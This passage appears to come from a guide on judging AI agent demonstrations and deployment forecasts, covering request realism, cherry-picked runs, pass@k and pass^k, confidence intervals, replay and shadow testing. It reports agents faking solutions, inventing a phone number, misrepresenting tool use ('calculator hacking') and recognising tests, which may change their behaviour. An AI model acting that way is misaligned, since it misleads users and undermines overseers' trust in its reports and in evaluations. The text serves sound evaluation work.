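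The current Devin uses much stronger models, so these results don't describe it. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Silas Alberti of Cognition says that the model gave Devin its best results so far on the company's internal testing benchmark, and that Devin's reports became clearer. His statement includes no success rate or description of the tasks, so a buyer would still have to run a trial like Answer.AI's, preferably with tasks drawn at random.

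### What real users tell a coding agent

Kim and colleagues measured how much information real requests contain and what effect missing information has. They took the requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and kept the first message of each session if it asked for new code or a bug fix. This gave them 1,589 messages, most of which developers had not written. Another language model had produced 542, and software tools had inserted or wrapped text in 273. Removing these and 56 other unsuitable messages left 718 requests written by people, which the researchers compared with 1,229 problems from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

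GPT-5.4 labelled the information in each request. Almost every request contained a problem statement, which describes the fault or the feature wanted. The table shows how often requests also included other information.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
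| Bug fixes: anything else, such as links or dates | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature requests: anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% had only a problem statement or a problem statement with some of the miscellaneous information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

These two percentages show that the total variation distance is at least 0.88 − 0.07, or 0.81, because sorting the requests more finely cannot reduce the distance. A limit of 0.81 on the change in the success rate is useless here, because it would allow every agent's success rate in the study to fall to zero.

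The 88% covers only messages written by people, and coding agents also receive other messages. If none of the 871 discarded messages were bare, bare requests would make up about 40% of the 1,589, and the lower limit on the distance would be 0.33. Plans written by another model may well contain more detail than a developer's note, so a company whose agents will receive such plans should keep them in its deployment sample.

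### A small drop from a large distance

To measure how much the missing information matters, Kim and colleagues rewrote the requests in 381 benchmark tasks in several ways, without changing the code or the grading tests. For the realistic version, they reduced every request to its bare form and reworded it in the casual, direct style of SWE-chat. Seven models attempted both versions three times, using the same agent software.

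All seven models did worse on the realistic version. Their average success rate fell 6.4 percentage points, from 46.8% to 40.4%, with individual drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0 points. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

Even this 6.4-point drop overstates the effect of moving from the benchmarks' mix of requests to the real one. The experiment compared requests that all contained every type of information with requests that were all bare, but the share of bare requests differs by only 81 percentage points between the two mixes. If we treat all other requests as equally informative, Δ is −0.81 × 6.4, or about −5 points.

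The agents probably lost so little because a coding agent can read the project and infer much of what the user left out. They took slightly more steps with bare requests, and six of the seven models cost more per task, by an average of 6.2%.

The small drop still changed the ranking. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. Small changes can reorder models with similar scores, so a buyer choosing between close competitors has more reason to care about realistic requests than one who wants only a rough success rate.

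The study could overstate or understate the loss. It didn't include the strongest models of the time, and its agents couldn't ask questions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at filling routine gaps from context and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. An agent that does this well would lose less. But the study's tasks came from well-known public projects, and an agent may find it harder to infer what a user wants from a company's poorly documented code.

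### Which missing information mattered

Four of the models also attempted versions with one type of information removed at a time. Their average success rate on bug fixes changed as follows.

| Change to the request | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Rewritten in a casual style, all information kept | 0.0 points |
| Miscellaneous information, environment and steps to reproduce removed | −1.8 points |
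| Desired behaviour removed as well | −8.0 points |

Nearly all the loss came from leaving out what the software should have done instead. Removing this information lowered each model's success rate by 7.1 to 8.9 points. Requests with the problem and the desired behaviour also did better than requests with the problem and miscellaneous information, by 3.8 to 6.1 points. A request's length is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps the agent.

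For feature requests, leaving out the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of this came from one model, which lost 7.1 points. The others lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Part of the effect of removing the desired behaviour may come from how success is checked. Each SWE-bench Pro problem comes with a list of requirements that describes the behaviour its tests check. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the problem before sorting the text, so removing the desired behaviour probably also removed some of the requirements. An agent could then write a fix that the user would have accepted and still fail the tests.

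The refund shop can run the same experiment. The agent may be able to find a missing order number in the customer's account, just as a coding agent finds the relevant file, but no database records whether the customer would prefer a replacement to a refund. If the agent does badly when a request omits that preference, the owner could have it ask every customer which they want.

Unlike earlier work, this study changes one property of a request at a time. In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang also rewrote benchmark problems to resemble developers' real messages, but Kim and colleagues point out that the rewriting changed several properties at once. Such a test can show that scores fall with realistic requests, but not whether users should add a fact or developers should train the agent on informal English.

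### Whether wording matters

Published results on wording appear to disagree. Kim and colleagues found small effects that varied by model. Casual wording that kept all the information changed success rates by between −1.6 and +0.9 points on bug fixes, and by between −3.9 and +0.7 points on feature requests. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but the uncertainty for a single model was large. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

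Rabanser and colleagues tested models with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats, and found that the models differed most in how well they handled rewording. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task and compared each model's success on these with its success on the original. Many models did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, although the newest generally did somewhat better than their predecessors. The researchers found it odd that models could cope with a failing tool but not with a rephrased instruction.

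A third explanation is that the scoring is at fault. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates. The study first scored the answers with the usual automatic rules. For multiple-choice questions, such a rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and does not use its written answer. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

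When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation across pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four openly available models. On mathematics questions, where the automatic rules recognised different ways of writing the same answer, the two methods gave almost identical results. This strongly suggests that the rigid rules, rather than the models, caused most of the variation.

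One reason the three results could be compatible is that an average can be stable while individual answers change. In the study by Hua, Tang and colleagues, people also checked a sample of the answers. For 73% of questions, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. A stable average doesn't help a customer whose refund fails because of how she phrased her request.

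Some paraphrases may also change more than the wording. Kim and colleagues instructed their rewriting model to preserve code, error messages and file names, and checked that it had. A looser paraphrase might make a deadline vague or drop a condition, and any resulting failure would come from the missing information. The rewritten medical cases of Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that this risk remains even with careful instructions.

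The models and tasks also differ. Rabanser and colleagues included models from early 2024, which may be more sensitive than the 2026 models that Kim and colleagues tested. A coding agent can check its reading of a request against the project's files, while an agent answering a question from the web may have only the question itself. Hua, Tang and colleagues studied questions with known answers, not agents that act over many steps, so their findings don't show that scoring explains the results for agents.

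Casual English probably has a small average effect on recent models if the facts stay the same. This conclusion doesn't cover a change of language, such as the switch from English to Chinese in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

### Testing information and wording together

The owner can answer the question for her own agent by preparing four versions of each request. Two include the facts that customers often leave out and two omit them, and each pair has one version in the presenter's wording and one in a customer's. As with prepared inputs, a second person checks that both versions in a pair contain the same facts. The success rates below are invented.

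| | Order number and reason included | Both missing |
|---|---|---|
| Presenter's wording | 92% | 78% |
| Customer's wording | 90% | 74% |

Missing information lowers the result by 14 to 16 points, and the customer's wording lowers it by 2 to 4. Together they lower it from 92% to 74%, a drop of 18 points, which is slightly more than the sum of the 14 and 2 points that each causes alone. Informal wording does a little more harm when facts are missing, perhaps because the agent has less information to check its interpretation against. Testing the wording only on complete requests would not have shown this extra harm.

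She should also run each version more than once, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same wording. Wording matters only if results differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording.

### Drawing the requests

A presenter can avoid most of these problems by giving up control over the choice of requests. The order of the steps is important:

1. Write down which messages are eligible, from which period, and which ones to exclude and why.
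2. Decide how many requests to run, and whether to draw them from the whole log or a set number from each kind.
3. Fix the final version of the agent and its instructions.
4. Have an outsider with no stake in the result draw the requests with a random number generator, and keep them from the presenter until the demonstration.
5. Keep each customer's words, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant remarks. Replace personal details with invented ones of the same form.
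6. Run every request drawn. If one cannot be run, report it and the reason instead of replacing it.
7. Label the drawn requests and the log with the same scheme, and report the differences in kind, information and wording.

The sampling rule is set before anyone sees the agent's results because excluding almost any request can seem reasonable once someone has seen the agent fail on it. If the agent succeeds on 74% of the shop's requests, a presenter needs to try only about 27 random ones to find 20 that work. The presenter could probably exclude most of the other seven as "too vague" or "not typical".

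A random sample of 20 requests can still be unusual. Drawing from each kind of task in proportion to its share of the log keeps the mix of tasks close to the log's. The draw within each kind is still random, so the information and wording in the requests will vary as they do in the log.

The presenter can still show a few favourite requests, for example to demonstrate an ability that customers rarely need. The presenter should put these under a separate heading and leave them out of the success rate.

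## Unreported attempts and what one success proves

An agent can succeed on one run of a request and fail on the next. Even if an outsider draws the requests at random, a presenter can still run each one several times and show only a run that worked.

### How selection weakens a success

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a request, independently each time. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is

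1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

With 20 attempts, even an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing a good recording.

Suppose the shop owner thinks the refund agent's success rate is either 90% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. If she watches one run that nobody selected and it succeeds, she should be 75% confident that she has the better agent, because a success is three times as likely from the 90% agent as from the 30% agent. If the presenter shows the best of five runs, a success is almost certain from the 90% agent and 83% likely from the 30% agent. That success favours the better agent by only 1.2 to 1, so her confidence should rise from 50% to about 55%.

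Knowing the number of attempts can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the presenter admits that the agent failed twice before it succeeded. The probability of that sequence is 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.9%, for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0.7² × 0.3, or 14.7%, for one that succeeds 30% of the time. The sequence is about 16 times as likely with the worse agent, although a recording of the third run alone would have seemed to favour the better one.

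Editing makes selection more powerful. If a video shows five tasks in a row and the agent succeeds on each 30% of the time, it would complete all five in a single take about once in 400 tries. A presenter who can attempt each task five times and join the successful takes has about a 40% chance of getting all five.

Presenters can also pick the best of several series of runs. An agent with an 80% success rate succeeds at least 19 times in about 7% of 20-run series, but the best of ten such series will be that good about half the time. Benchmark scores can be selected in the same way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent and its settings, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 22.3% but scored from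 19.8% to 25.2%, even with a setting meant to make the model's output repeatable, so publishing only its best score would have overstated its average by about three points.

### A film made from hundreds of clips

The Toronto company Shy Kids made the short film *Air Head* in early 2024 with a prototype of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, recalls "hundreds of generations" of 10 to 20 seconds each for a minute and a half of finished film. He guesses that the team generated about 300 times as much footage as it used.

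These figures don't quite agree. Three hundred times 90 seconds is 7.5 hours, or at least 1,350 clips of 20 seconds. Between 200 and 900 clips would give a ratio between 22 and 200. Each clip also took 10 to 20 minutes to generate, so making 1,350 one at a time would have taken at least 225 hours, but the team finished the film in a week and a half to two weeks. Hundreds of clips seems more likely, and the broadcaster DW also reports hundreds of prompts.

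The team still had to edit the chosen clips, recolouring the balloon, removing faces that Sora had drawn on it, speeding up clips that had come out in slow motion and increasing the resolution. According to Tom's Guide's *Remember the ballon head Sora video*, viewers had been led to believe that the clips appeared as Sora generated them.

Cederberg's estimate that asking for a camera pan worked about six times in ten is closer to a success rate for Sora than 1 in 300 is, because film-makers routinely shoot far more than they use and a discarded clip isn't necessarily a failure. But anyone who took the film as typical of what Sora produced from a single prompt would still have greatly overestimated Sora.

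### At least one success, or all of them

Shy Kids needed only one good clip for each shot, and bad clips only took up their time. The relevant measure for such work is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers first used it for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from many candidates.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a stricter measure for customer service agents. They defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimates are

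pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. The tester then averages each over all tasks. For example, suppose the refund agent succeeds in six of eight runs of one request. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. On the benchmark's retail tasks in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight.

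A demonstration often shows pass@k because the presenter can discard failures before anyone sees them. The shop can't discard a failed refund. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that when an agent operates software, each attempt changes the application's state. If the agent pays the wrong customer on its first attempt, paying the right one on its second doesn't recover the money.

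Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the difference by running each of 507 business tasks, including refunds, 20 times. The table shows four of the 18 models they tested.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
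| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have single-attempt success rates about one percentage point apart. A presenter who could retry each task up to 20 times could show a success on 94% of tasks with Kimi-K3 and 71% with GPT-6 Astra. But the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. The paper's pass^20 for Kimi-K3 is 17.6%, higher than the table's figure, because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Under that formula, a task solved in 19 of 20 runs still counts for 36%.

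*Bank-World* (2026) found a similar reversal on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six on all eight.

Which measure matters depends on how people will use the agent. A customer who wants one refund needs the agent to succeed on a single attempt. A bookkeeper who gives it the same job every month needs it to succeed every time, which is what pass^k measures. A reseller with ten different refund requests needs a different measure, because pass^k covers only repetitions of the same task. If an agent always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^10 is 50%, but it will complete ten randomly chosen tasks without a failure only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰).

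### Why attempts are rarely independent

Some tasks were much easier for Kimi-K3 than others. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on 68 of the 507 tasks and in none on 31. If its attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, pass^k would be pᵏ and pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at its average of 57.4%, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 67,000 and fail 20 times in a row on practically none.

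*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this effect always goes in the same direction. When attempts share a hidden condition, such as a task's difficulty, the prompt or the state of a cache, pass^k is equal to or higher than the simple formula's result, and pass@k is equal to or lower than it. For example, if every task has a 50% success rate, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%. If half the tasks always succeed and half always fail, both are 50%.

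The simple formulas can therefore make the owner too pessimistic about an easy request that comes up every day and too optimistic about retrying a hard one. Five attempts during a payment service outage will probably all fail, and a failed attempt may leave a half-finished refund that makes the next attempt harder. *Bank-World* notes that pass^k forecasts future runs only if attempts at a given task are independent and nobody changes the set-up.

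Repeated runs can also be too similar to show much. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs, then had a small script repeat them without using any information from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. The researchers proved that if nothing in the environment changes, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k, where k is the number of model runs available to supply a successful recording. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, the design and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

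A smooth run from a rehearsed starting state may also show only that somebody found the right sequence of steps. The owner can test for this by changing the customer's name, the order number and the amount just before the run.

### What 20 runs can show

In the refund demonstration, 19 of the 20 runs succeeded. If the 20 requests were a random sample from the shop's traffic, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 75% to nearly 100%. An agent with a true rate of 75% would get at least 19 right in about 2.4% of such samples, which is just below the usual cut-off of 2.5%.

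An agent that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20. As a rule of thumb, n successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

The interval most often taught to students, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when every run succeeds, as if 20 runs had proved perfection. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval:

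[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives an interval of 76% to 99% for 19 successes in 20 runs, and 84% to 100% for 20 successes in 20 runs.

None of these formulas corrects for selective reporting. If the presenter had made 30 runs and left out ten failures, the true record would be 19 out of 30, with an interval from 44% to 80%. The formulas also overstate the evidence if the 20 runs were five requests run four times each. Even if all 20 runs succeeded, the agent might fail on up to 45% of customers' requests, since an agent with that failure rate would succeed on five randomly chosen requests about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

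The presenter also has to recognise a success correctly. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed a record, received no explicit error in its last tool reply and ended the conversation normally. These runs looked successful, and only a comparison with the correct final state of the database revealed the failure. Even if all 41,827 successful runs had also ended this way, only 44% of the runs that looked successful would have been successes. The proportion would be higher for the best models alone.

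### Evaluations that look for what is possible

Some researchers create favourable conditions on purpose. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, argue that institutions need early warning of what AI agents can do at their best, because something possible today only with help and a large budget may soon be routine. Average scores can hide such abilities when an agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots). Open-world evaluations therefore let people help the agent past such obstacles, and rely on a close reading of its logs.

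In the group's first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the forms, certificates, privacy policy and review that Apple requires than in the programming. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with the agent software OpenClaw, and gave the agent a virtual Mac and the accounts it would need. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50. Two dry runs, which stopped short of contacting Apple, revealed faults in the setup, which the team fixed.

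In the real run, the agent built an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. Development and submission cost about $25, but the total was about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes. Partway through, it changed its method without being told to and cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

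The team intervened five times. Four of these resulted from Apple's rules or the team's own set-up. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on its security dialogs, and the agent software crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the team had already given it. When Apple's form required a telephone number, the agent also made one up instead of asking. The team discovered this only when it reviewed the logs, and Apple had approved the app anyway. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing.

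The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps by the thousand. One success can matter a lot here because a spammer can tolerate many failures, so the relevant measure is closer to pass@k than to pass^k. If 30% of submissions succeeded, at $25 each, a published app would cost only about $83, not counting the cost of waiting for Apple. An honest developer with one app to publish would find a 30% success rate far less useful.

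Dry runs and human help are compatible with a claim that an agent can do a task, as long as the researchers describe them. A dry run lets researchers tell a fault in the set-up from a limit of the agent. But making several full submissions and reporting only the one that Apple accepted would be hidden selection. Human help is acceptable only with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and submitted solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. With guidance from people, one succeeded. Leaving the guidance out of the report would have credited the agent with work it couldn't do alone.

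Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state exactly which ability they are testing, record when, why and how people intervened, report the cost, and publish the logs. Evaluators should also give the number of full attempts, including failed ones, as in the run record for the refund demonstration. The researchers warn against using such evaluations to compare agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could answer objections.

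Favourable conditions also make a failure more informative. In a later evaluation by the same project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. If they had failed in a short trial on a small budget, they might only have needed more time or money. Two projects from mid-2026 are too few to show what agents can't do, especially as newer models come out every few months.

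## Estimating performance in deployment

The refund agent succeeded in 19 of the presenter's 20 runs, but those runs had the presenter's mix of requests. The owner can estimate the success rate for the shop's mix by reweighting, which means multiplying the agent's success rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of the log, then adding the products.

| Kind of request | Demonstrated successes | Share of log | Contribution to success rate |
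|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 14 of 14 | 40% | 40 points |
| Changed order | 4 of 4 | 25% | 25 points |
| Disputed charge | 1 of 2 | 15% | 7.5 points |
| Unclear request | Never shown | 20% | 0 to 20 points |
| Total | 19 of 20 | 100% | 72.5 to 92.5 points |

The estimate is 72.5% if the agent fails on every unclear request and 92.5% if it succeeds on all of them. The presenter's figure of 95% is higher than both.

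Reweighting can't estimate how well the agent handles unclear requests, because the demonstration included none. In effect, reweighting multiplies each run by the ratio of the deployment share to the demonstration share. Each simple refund counts as 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57 of a run, and each disputed charge as 0.15/0.10, or 1.5 runs. For unclear requests, the ratio is 0.20/0, which is undefined. A presenter might drop the unclear requests and scale the other shares up to 100%, which gives 72.5/80, or 91%. That assumes the agent does as well on unclear requests as on the others. It would be the right estimate only if employees handled all the unclear requests themselves.

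The range also leaves out the uncertainty in each demonstrated rate. The agent succeeded in one of two runs on disputed charges, which is compatible with almost any success rate, and this uncertainty alone could move the total by about 7 points in either direction. More runs on the least-tested kinds of request would quickly narrow the estimate. If the owner ran 20 unclear requests and the agent succeeded on half, those requests would contribute 10 points to the total, give or take about 4, instead of anything from 0 to 20.

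### Testing the four conditions

Reweighting corrects only the mix of requests. It still uses success rates from runs with tidy inputs, a warm start, no faults and the presenter's wording. To measure how those four conditions affect the success rate, the owner draws 200 requests at random from her log sample, so that the mix matches the shop's. She runs them first under the demonstration's conditions, then with one condition at a time changed to match the shop, and finally with all four changed. She uses the same success check throughout. The results are invented for illustration.

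| Condition | Success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything prepared | 88% | |
| Live inputs only: photographs and documents as they arrived | 82% | 6 points |
| Live state only: records and starting states as in the shop | 84% | 4 points |
| Realistic faults only: drawn from incident records at the live rate | 85% | 3 points |
| Customers' own wording only, including whatever they left out | 80% | 8 points |
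| All four | 61% | 27 points |

The 88% falls within the reweighted range, and the 61% falls well below it. Reweighting adequately accounted for the mix of requests, but success rates were lower in the shop's conditions than in the demonstration.

A small average loss can hide a large loss on some requests. Only about 22% of the shop's requests encounter a fault, so an average loss of 3 points over all requests means a loss of about 14 points on those that do.

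### Why the losses don't add up

The four single losses add up to 21 points, but the joint loss is 27. The extra 6 points might be chance, or they might mean that the conditions make each other worse. For example, an agent may cope with a stale record when the customer explains what happened, but not when her message leaves it out.

If p₀ is the success rate with everything prepared, p₁ to p₄ are the rates with one live condition and p₁₂₃₄ is the rate with all four, then

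Extra loss = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3p₀ − p₁₂₃₄

Suppose each of the six conditions had used 200 different requests, or 1,200 in total. Each rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/200, and the variance of p₀ counts nine times because the formula multiplies p₀ by 3. The standard error of the extra loss is then about 9 points, and a 95% interval runs from −12 to 24 points, so the estimated loss of 6 points could easily be due to chance. If the owner had divided 200 requests in total among the six conditions, the standard error would have been about 23 points.

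Using the same 200 requests in every condition removes much of this noise. The weights in the formula add up to zero, so a request that succeeds everywhere or fails everywhere doesn't affect the result. Suppose the 24 requests that fail with everything prepared also fail in every other condition. Among the other 176, suppose 30 fail only when all four conditions are live, and each adds one to the count of extra failures. Another 18 each subtract one, for instance because they fail under two separate conditions but can fail only once in the joint test. The net is 12 extra failures, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

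Even this interval, from about −1 to 13 points, includes zero. The owner would need several hundred more requests to establish that the conditions reinforce each other. The size of the extra loss also depends on what she expects without any interaction. Subtracting the single losses from 88% predicts 67%. If she instead assumes that each condition spoils a fixed proportion of the remaining successes, the prediction is 69% and the extra loss is 8 points.

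She can use the result without settling this. Customers will meet all four conditions, so her estimate for deployment is the measured 61%, whatever the single losses add up to. She used the same requests throughout, and the joint loss of 27 points has a 95% interval of 21 to 33 points.

The single losses suggest where to look for repairs, but a repair may raise the success rate in the shop by more or less than the matching loss. To measure a repair's effect there, the owner can run four more conditions, each with one part prepared and the other three live. If complete messages raised the success rate from 61% to 73%, a better web form would add 12 points in live use, even though customers' wording alone lowered the rate by only 8 points.

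The owner also needs to know how employees score on the same check. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers who reviewed 296 AI-generated code changes also reviewed human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, and the researchers scaled the AI results against that figure. If the shop's graders approved only 85% of employees' refunds, the agent's 61% would look less alarming than if employees scored 100%.

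### Forecasts from replayed conversations

The experiment is a form of replay, in which a new system handles requests that an earlier system or an employee already handled. Williams and colleagues used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They cut each logged conversation after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count the replies that showed misbehavior. After release, they counted misbehavior in live conversations the same way and compared the two rates.

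Results from Williams and colleagues show why a test built from real requests still needs a random sample. OpenAI keeps sets of production prompts on which earlier models did badly, and warns in its system card for GPT-5.4 that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues used such sets as a baseline. Among types of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replaying randomly sampled conversations. Across all the types of misbehaviour they tracked, including deception about the use of tools, replay was right 84% of the time.

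Replay did less well against a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better estimate for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour but was no better overall. It gave the better estimate for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A shop that replaces its agent with a nearly identical version may therefore learn little more from replay than from last month's results.

The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live system. Without these differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

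For an agent, the main difficulty is that old conversations don't come with working tools. If the new agent looks up something its predecessor didn't, the log contains no answer. Williams and colleagues had a language model supply the missing replies, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, past replies to similar calls and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to tell which of two runs was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, close to the 50% expected of a perfect simulation, and 11.6% of the time without them. The refund agent needs less, mainly the order and payment records as they stood when each message arrived.

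Replay still fixes the earlier part of the conversation, so the agent may have to continue from a customer's answer to an employee's question when it would have asked a different one. Replay can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

### Silent running and gradual release

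Silent running, or shadow mode, solves the problem of old data because the agent and the employee handle each request at the same time with the same records.

The owner can compare the agent's decisions with the employees', but because employees make mistakes, the agent's success rate can be higher or lower than its rate of agreement with them. Suppose the agent agrees with them on 85% of requests, each request has one right answer, and employees are right 95% of the time. If all the employees' mistakes are among the agreements, the agent is right 80% of the time. If they are all among the disagreements and the agent is right in each of those cases, it is right 90% of the time. The owner therefore has to check the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements against the payment records.

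Silent running also can't show the effects of the agent's own actions. When the employee sends the refund, the order record changes, and the agent's next step starts from a state it didn't create.

A gradual release includes those consequences. The owner sends a small, randomly chosen share of customers to the agent and the rest to employees, and increases the share if the results stay good. She should assign customers rather than single requests, so that no customer switches between the agent and employees in the middle of a dispute.

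If the agent gets 5% of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests, it handles about 50 a month, which is enough for a rough check of the forecast. Given chance variation in both the 200 test requests and the 50 live ones, 23 to 38 successes would be consistent with the forecast of 61%. A result of 18 would mean that the test had left out something important.

Fifty requests are too few to find rare faults. If 1% of requests lose their confirmation, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 in the first month will. Some errors take weeks to appear because the customer has to notice the wrong sum on her bank statement. A release to 5% of customers also doesn't show how the system handles the load from all of them during a sale. Unlike replay, it costs money and loses goodwill, since about 20 of the 50 customers would need an employee to fix the problem.

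### Whether the agent recognises a test

The owner's 200 test requests predict live performance only if the agent handles them as it would live requests. Language models often detect that they are being tested, and may then act differently.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) reports that in 14% of test samples, GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Two later studies compare tests with real use. Williams and colleagues examined GPT-5.2. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar live situations. The figures for this second study come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

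| What the researchers counted | Models | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model, when asked, labels the record of a run as a test | GPT-5.2 | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | GPT-5.2 | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test | Six models | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

The difference between the two GPT-5.2 rows shows how much the result depends on the method. A model can nearly always identify a conventional test when asked, but it mentions that it might be in a test much less often on its own. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". In replayed conversations, all the researchers' measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in live conversations.

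Replaying real conversations won't permanently keep models from recognizing a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that a replay is artificial, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may not seem so to the next.

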